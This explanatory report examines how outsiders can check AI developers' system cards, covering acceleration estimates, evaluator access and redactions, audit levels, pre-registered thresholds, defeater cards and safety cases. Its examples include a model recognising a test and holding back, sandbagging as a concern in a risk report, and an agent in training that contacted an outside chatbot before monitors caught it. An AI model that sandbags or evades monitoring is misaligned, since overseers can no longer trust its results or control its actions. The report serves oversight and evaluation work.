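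Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

### Comparing the measures

Most of these statements use a factor of about 2, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Statement | What is speeding up | Compared with | Causes that count |
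|---|---|---|---|
| August risk report: not yet 2 | Anthropic's research | The same work without AI | AI |
| Opus 5.5 card: no sustained 2 | The pace of development | Not stated in the summary | AI |
| METR's estimate: about 2 | Models' improvement on well-specified tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 | All |
| Anthropic's threshold: 2 | Capability progress, observed or expected | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | All, if AI is a plausible main reason |

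METR's estimate doesn't refute either of Anthropic's statements, because it covers October and includes every cause, whereas Anthropic was writing about earlier months and only about AI's contribution. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. An index that rises 1.9 times as fast as before has sped up by 0.9 times its old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the top. METR's figures therefore don't settle whether the card's claim was true.

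The calculation may also understate AI's total effect on research, because comparing the two periods leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

The private report is stronger evidence against the August wording than METR's estimate is. "Not yet by a factor of 2" matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers would not have guessed that the estimate was just below 2 or that Anthropic thought the true figure might well be higher. METR could point this out because it had read both versions.

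Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. The disagreement is partly about how to count AI's share of the progress. METR's central estimate is just about high enough if overall progress has to double and AI only has to be a plausible reason for it. The estimate is too low if AI alone has to double the pace, which is the more natural reading of the Opus 5.5 card.

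Anthropic's declaration in November doesn't settle this, because it relied on expected progress. An expectation is harder for outsiders to test than a measurement, since the evidence for it is largely the company's own forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic shared forecasts for a future model. In the September card, Anthropic described only its internal measures. Dated forecasts of this kind could show whether it already expected, at that time, to meet the threshold.

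Higher figures also circulated, but they were about people's productivity. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In July, METR (2026) had estimated that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. It based this estimate on Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed the code was as good and concise as before.

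Cotra explains how staff could work 10 times faster while the models improve only twice as fast. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Assuming for simplicity that the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times as much work, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

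AP (2026) also broadened METR's finding by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figure concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not apply to more complex work.

### What the redactions leave to trust

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

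Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since describing what speeds up AI research could help its competitors. But the redactions affect the most disputed part of the case. Cotra reports that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but have little information for judging the 80% figure.

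They can't fully reproduce the trend from public models either. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress hasn't changed. Including recent internal models makes that explanation less likely and raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic card, to about 1.9.

### Judging an evaluator's sentence in a card

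A sentence about outside testing is informative if it covers what access the evaluator had, how long they had, who could change or block the findings, and who paid. METR's terms with Anthropic varied considerably over three months. METR had the narrowest access for its October work, reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

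| METR's work | Access | Time | Anthropic's control over the text | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | The model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | 10 business days of model access | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model, which METR tested on five tasks, among other evidence | 10 business days of model access | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text | None |
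| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Not stated; "relatively lightweight" | Could redact or veto publication; made no redactions | Not stated |
| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this | None, but free tokens |

A developer could write "METR reviewed our evidence" after any of the four, though the last is much stronger evidence than the others. An evaluator's access determines which mistakes they can find. The October reviewers could notice a gap in Anthropic's argument, but they could not have checked whether a figure in the internal report matched the underlying data.

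A right to veto publication weakens a favourable review even if the developer never uses it, because readers can't know how many unfavourable reviews went unpublished. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a new approach to independent evaluators. A right to redact is less of a problem if the evaluator can say where the redactions mattered, as METR did in November.

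Money is a less obvious issue with METR than with a commercial auditor. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and tokens (credits for using the models), which it uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations. An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill to get access again, so being unpaid doesn't make it fully independent.

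If the Heron 2 card said only "External testing was consistent with our assessment," readers would not know who tested the model, under what conditions, or what the testers found. A better sentence would be "An outside laboratory tested the released version for 30 days without safeguards, took no payment, could publish without our consent, and found that novices did no better with Heron 2 than with a search engine." A reader could ask the laboratory whether each part was true.

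Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

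The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company may have good reason to protect some information even from an evaluator it works with. But if employees aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator, they are likely to say less, and the evaluator may not realise what is missing. An agreement listing what staff can discuss would protect both the company and the evaluator.

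### Proposals for graded audits

Financial auditors inspect a company's records and publish an opinion on its accounts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for similar audits of the leading AI developers. They define an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, and would examine the whole company because a model can cause harm before it is released.

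Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge particular systems. The paper recommends this level for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more access to non-public information and makes them less dependent on the company's statements. They also assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
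- AAL-3 would leave auditors with fewer assumptions to take for granted, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, which isn't feasible yet either, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

METR's November assessment had some features of AAL-2, including the use of internal data and interviews. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from company records and did not test Anthropic's unreleased models. METR also studied one question instead of the company's risks as a whole.

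An auditor could settle several questions that readers of a card can only ask the developer. The auditor could compare a public summary with the private estimate behind it, which would have caught the difference in how Anthropic described its acceleration in August. The auditor could also find out whether a developer had left out bad results, whether it had tested the version it released, and whether its published list of incidents was complete.

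An audit could not settle how much risk is acceptable. In November, an auditor could have confirmed what Anthropic's staff expected of future models and why, but not whether those expectations were right.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If an auditor approved Heron's safeguards on the assumption that a particular filter was running, the approval would end when the developer removed the filter. Brundage and colleagues also suggest combining periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major incidents and automated monitoring of the product.

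Companies that choose and pay their auditors may look for lenient ones. The paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contract terms, for waiting periods when people move between auditors and AI companies, and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. It also recommends a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI developers, including METR, so they have experience of this work and stand to benefit if demand for it grows.

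Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could become a box-ticking exercise and that auditors are scarce. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which leaves little time to train more auditors. Even good auditors may miss deliberate concealment until AAL-4, the highest level, becomes feasible. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report moderately encouraging, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An AAL-2 audit would test part of that presumption, but only AAL-4 is meant to make it unnecessary.

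## Writing a card whose claims can be refuted

Even an auditor with full access can't refute a claim that has no definite meaning. Only the developer can define what its claims mean, and this is easiest before testing starts. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its card can list its claims, set the tests and thresholds before seeing results, write down what would undermine each claim, release as much evidence as is safe, and log later changes. Researchers have proposed a form or a rule for most of these steps. Several of the proposals come from academic publishing or drone engineering, so system card authors have to adapt them.

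### List the claims and their limits

Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers who submit papers with safety claims to attach a claim inventory. It would list each claim's scope, the material someone would need to evaluate it, who may see that material, and what remains uncertain. They estimate this would take several hours. An inventory for a system card with dozens of claims would take longer, though probably much less time than the tests.

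The scope statement has four parts:

- the version tested, such as a training snapshot, a version with fewer refusals or the product on sale
- the environment, meaning whether the test took place offline or in live use
- the other components that were running, such as monitoring software or staff who review flagged cases
- the known sources of error, such as how often an AI judge disagrees with human raters

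If authors leave these out, Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat the claim as limited in scope, however much evidence the authors have released.

### Fix the test and the threshold before seeing the results

Clinical trials provide some evidence that pre-registering a test matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it did stop researchers from picking whichever outcome looked best.

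For an AI model, the registered plan should specify the version, the number of attempts, the tools, the scoring rule and the threshold. It should also specify how awkward cases, such as cheating, will be scored. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so a developer that chose the rule after seeing the results could have picked the one that gave the estimate it wanted.

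If the plan contains dangerous details, the developer can publish a hash of it instead. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single letter produces a different code. When the developer later shows the plan to a reviewer, the reviewer can confirm that it matches the published hash. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the one that fits its results, so developers should also have to say how many plans they registered.

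Even complete documentation may omit the commitments a developer made before a test. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards combine information about a benchmark, a model and a test run. They designed the cards around details that developers are likely to publish anyway, and left prior commitments to separate registration systems. An author who fills in a card therefore needs to link it to the registered plan.

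### Write down what would undermine the claim

A defeater is a fact that, if found, would undermine a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers in *Defeater Cards* and designed a form for recording a single defeater. The form covers what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, and how the developer will respond. They intended it for systems such as drones and medical devices, but the fields also suit an AI model. The table compares their drone example with an entry for Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections.

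| Field | Drone | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The drone reliably detects all nearby aircraft and other hazards in the air | The model can break into fewer than 5% of well-protected networks |
| Defeater | The sensors disagree, and the drone switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it | The model recognises a simulated network and holds back |
| Hidden assumption | Sensor errors follow the same pattern everywhere | The model tries as hard in a test as it would for an attacker |
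| Trigger | Glare near the horizon or partial cloud | Networks without ordinary traffic |
| Frequency | 15% of 100 test missions | The model mentions a test in 20% of attempts |
| Response | Keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun | Repeat the test on more realistic networks |
| Remaining risk | Some drones can't use this fix | The model may recognise a test without mentioning it |

Gohar and colleagues found that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". The fields on triggers and frequency make it obvious that such an entry is incomplete. The EU Code's Measure 7.2 also requires developers to state conditions that would overturn their reasoning, but it allows vague ones.

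Filling in the form doesn't guarantee good reasoning. In the drone example, Gohar and colleagues treat delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violating a 2-second limit, although a delay of 1.6 seconds would not. Their fix also addresses sun glare but not the radar interference they mention elsewhere on the card. A reader can spot both problems because the card includes the reasoning.

### Release the evidence at the widest safe level

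Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a claim carry more weight when more people can examine its evidence.

| Level | When it applies | What the author provides | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | A normal scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Full evidence for approved reviewers, and a public summary with reasons for the redactions | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
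| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim, and why nobody outside may see the evidence | Background information only |

The same paper can use all three levels. In their invented example, the authors publicly report that training raised a model's refusal rate on a set of weapons prompts from 71% to 94%, an increase of 23 points (95% confidence interval: 19.4 to 26.7). A confidential panel reviews their claim that the model is below a danger threshold. They also mention that 90 days of monitoring showed no worsening of incidents, but they may not use this to justify a release because nobody outside can review the monitoring data.

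The restricted level will sometimes force a developer to weaken a true claim. That seems acceptable, because readers can't distinguish a true claim with secret evidence from a false one. This also gives the developer a reason to find a reviewer it trusts. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let reviewers challenge the author's choice of level, to stop a company from marking embarrassing evidence as dangerous.

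Confidential review takes an estimated 40 to 60 hours of work for each paper, spread over a panel of five to seven people. If the evidence contains nothing hazardous, one qualified reviewer could do the job.

Developers already use something like the controlled level. Anthropic (2025) removed text from its pilot risk report if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It showed the full text to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

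When outsiders review the evidence, the card should state the terms of their review. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends reporting six things about an evaluation: who carried it out, its scope, its methods, the evaluators' access and resources, the integrity of the process, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Integrity includes how the developer chose the evaluators and who paid them. If evaluators want privacy, the card can describe their backgrounds as a group. It should also state which changes would make the evaluation obsolete, such as a new version of the model.

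Evaluation Cards help the author identify exactly what a public test score measures. Reuel and colleagues trace a score through up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a single scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a set called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Without that detail, an outsider could rerun the wrong test.

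Developers have been worse than third parties at recording their settings. Where both had reported results, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields that Reuel and colleagues checked, and developers had filled in none. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported results for the same combination, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. A developer could prevent many disputes over such differences by publishing the settings file with the score.

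### Prove which model produced the score

Even if a developer publishes every test prompt, outsiders may not know whether it tested the same model it sells. Cryptography and secure hardware can help them check without revealing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

With cryptography, the developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. After the test, the developer generates a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the committed weights turned a given input into a given output. If the product's answers come with proofs tied to the same commitment, a customer knows that the product uses the weights that were tested.

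Generating the proofs is slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proving 2,400 answers one after another would take 25 days, and frontier models are probably far larger. Newer methods may be faster.

Secure hardware is much faster. The processor runs the test in an isolated area and signs a statement identifying the code and weights it loaded. An outsider checks the signature using a key from the manufacturer. This setup can keep the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the tester. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries. But the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

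Neither method shows that the test was a good one. The developer of Heron 2 could prove that the model scored 31% on a set of irrelevant questions. It could also run 20 tests and prove only the most flattering result, so it should set out its test plan before proving any results.

### Log what changes

Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. On 3 June it logged a correction that named the section and changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". This is a good entry because it gives both the old and new wording. An evaluator who had read only the first version might have given the model too few tokens, obtained a lower score, and wrongly accused Anthropic of inflating its result.

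The log should also cover changes to the product. If Heron's developer loosens a filter, the developer needs to recheck every claim that depends on it. A claim inventory makes it possible to find those claims in a few minutes.

### Rewrite "the model poses low cyber risk"

Heron's developer first has to decide which danger it means. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold is a useful starting point. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. However, "many" and "well-protected" still need definitions.

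| Step | What the developer adds | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Breaking into fully updated networks without human guidance | Say that it meant some other danger |
| Version | The 3 March version, with safeguards off and reasoning effort at maximum | Blame a failure on the wrong version |
| Test | Ten attempts at each of 60 networks that an outside laboratory built and kept secret | Choose easy targets for a reassuring result |
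| Threshold | A 5% limit, registered on 1 February | Raise the limit after a bad result |
| Defeater | Evidence that the model held back | Ignore a flaw in the test |
| Consequence | Blocking all offensive cyber work | Accept the bad result and carry on |

Suppose the model fails to get into any of the 60 networks. The card could then say:

> With safeguards off and reasoning effort at maximum, the 3 March version of Heron 2 can break into fewer than 5% of networks like those in the laboratory's test. We registered the 5% limit on 1 February. In the test, the model had ten attempts at each of 60 networks and broke into none. We will withdraw the claim if the laboratory finds a rate above 5% in a larger test, or if anyone shows that the model held back because it recognised the test. If we withdraw it, we will tell customers within five days and block all offensive cyber work until we have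 stronger safeguards.

The number 60 comes from the threshold. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5%. With 20 networks, a model with that rate would fail on all of them 36% of the time, so 20 failures would be weak evidence that the rate is below 5%.

The finished claim is much narrower than "low cyber risk". It doesn't cover phishing or the help the model could give a skilled attacker who guides it. The developer can add claims about those dangers, but it shouldn't use this one to justify calling cyber risk "low".

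### Connect the claims in an argument

A list of good claims may not be enough to show that a model is safe enough to release. A safety case connects the claims to that conclusion. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. An argument is the rule that explains why the evidence supports the claim, and system cards often omit it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes close to this form. It classifies misalignment by severity and by whether it appears across many inputs or only a few. For each kind, several steps would have to occur before a catastrophe, and most of the report's eight numbered claims explain why one of those steps is unlikely. The claim about covert capabilities matters most. Anthropic has already seen examples of some kinds of misalignment, so for those its argument depends on the later steps being unlikely.

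An example with invented numbers shows why the structure helps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain misalignment exists, a 10% chance that the model could then act on it undetected, and a 10% chance that this would lead to catastrophe. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 0.2%. If someone showed that the model could certainly act undetected, the risk would rise tenfold, to 2%. Readers can see which claim to dispute and how much refuting it would change the overall risk. Anthropic mostly uses words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers, so readers have to guess the size of that change.

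The February report made four such claims, with the evidence for each in its own subsections. It also had sections on the limitations of Anthropic's safeguards and on how they had changed since the previous report. Under the claim that the models had limited hidden reasoning and limited ability to work independently, Anthropic asked whether sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) could distort the evidence. This is a defeater, although Anthropic didn't call it one. To make the argument refutable, Anthropic would need to state how much sandbagging would change its rating.

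Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers write a detailed specification and test the design against it. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. OpenAI accepts in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that this makes the same rigour hard to reach, and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It still wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. California requires a transparency report at release, which is much later.

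OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also ties decisions about a model to evidence. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI must review the model and its safeguards before moving the model from research to staff use, and again before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders could check such a decision only if they could see the evidence OpenAI had and the standard that evidence had to meet.

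OpenAI also claims that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A reviewer with the system's logs could refute this unusually precise claim, but it doesn't cover the time before someone gives the order. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors took up to 15 minutes to detect that an agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. A safety case would therefore need another claim about how quickly staff decide to give the order.

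### Why cards come out thin

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people at a large technology company and had them answer questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*. Participants often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know. They also didn't connect the questions with the ethical problems that had inspired them. They wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools and to be automated as much as possible.

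In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) tested software that prompts data scientists to write a model card, especially its ethics sections, while they develop the model. In a laboratory study, the software improved the quality of the documentation.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, add that documentation takes time and mental effort, and that developers often give it low priority. Time can't be the whole explanation, since the Hugging Face employee in Liang and colleagues' experiment needed only about 40 minutes per card. Time probably explains even less at a frontier developer that publishes 300 pages, where commercial secrecy and legal caution seem more likely reasons for a missing threshold.

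### Templates and box-ticking

Critics of templates can point out that a language model can now fill them in. Toma and colleagues had one write cards for 48 popular models, using the models' files and research papers. It got 54% of the cards entirely right, and the rest typically had a mistake in one section. Its text differed more from the human version in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. If software can write most of a card, a complete card is poor evidence that anyone thought hard about the model.

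Developers can also abuse defeaters. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer lists many trivial problems and leaves out the serious ones. They haven't yet tested their cards in a user study, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

The objection is strongest against forms that ask only for descriptions. A developer that writes "we will block all offensive cyber work if the rate exceeds 5%" has made a promise, whether a person or a machine drafted the sentence. The developer could guard against a selective list of defeaters by letting an external evaluator add to the list and by publishing a reply to any additions it rejects.

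### The price of being precise

A developer that admits a specific fault may suffer more than a rival that says nothing. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological safeguards that had lasted about eleven months, which led to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Axios ran a similarly unwelcome headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But candour can also win people over. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming information that it "did not have to disclose".

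A precise claim can also be true and fail its test by bad luck. If Heron 2 could break into only 1% of networks, below the 5% limit, it would still have a 45% chance of getting into at least one of the 60. If any success counted as a failure of the test, an honest developer would often have to withdraw a true claim. The developer could instead test 93 networks and allow one success. This would be about as strict towards a model with a true rate of 5%, but the chance of wrongly failing the 1% model would fall to 24%. A still larger test that allowed more successes could reduce that chance further.

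If only one company publishes thresholds and defeaters (findings that would refute its safety claims), it is at a disadvantage because it is the only one that others can publicly show to have broken its commitments. This is a good reason to require every frontier developer to publish them, but it doesn't justify letting all developers stay vague.

### Cards that nobody outside checks

A company may benefit from writing a careful card even if no outsider tests it. When Gohar and colleagues filled in a defeater card for a molecular device, they had to write down assumptions about chemical reactions that were unstated in the original safety argument. Staff who register a threshold will also find it harder to persuade themselves later that a higher one was always reasonable.

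But colleagues tend to share the same blind spots. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's February claim about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The claim got through the company's own drafting, presumably because the people who wrote it thought the survey was enough.

A company without an external evaluator can at least ask staff who didn't work on the model to try to refute its claims. Gohar and colleagues recommend trying defeater cards first where one team builds a system and another maintains it, because the maintainers have to understand reasoning they didn't write. Heron's developer could give its list of claims to a team that didn't work on the model a month before release, and let that team delay the launch if it finds a defeater.
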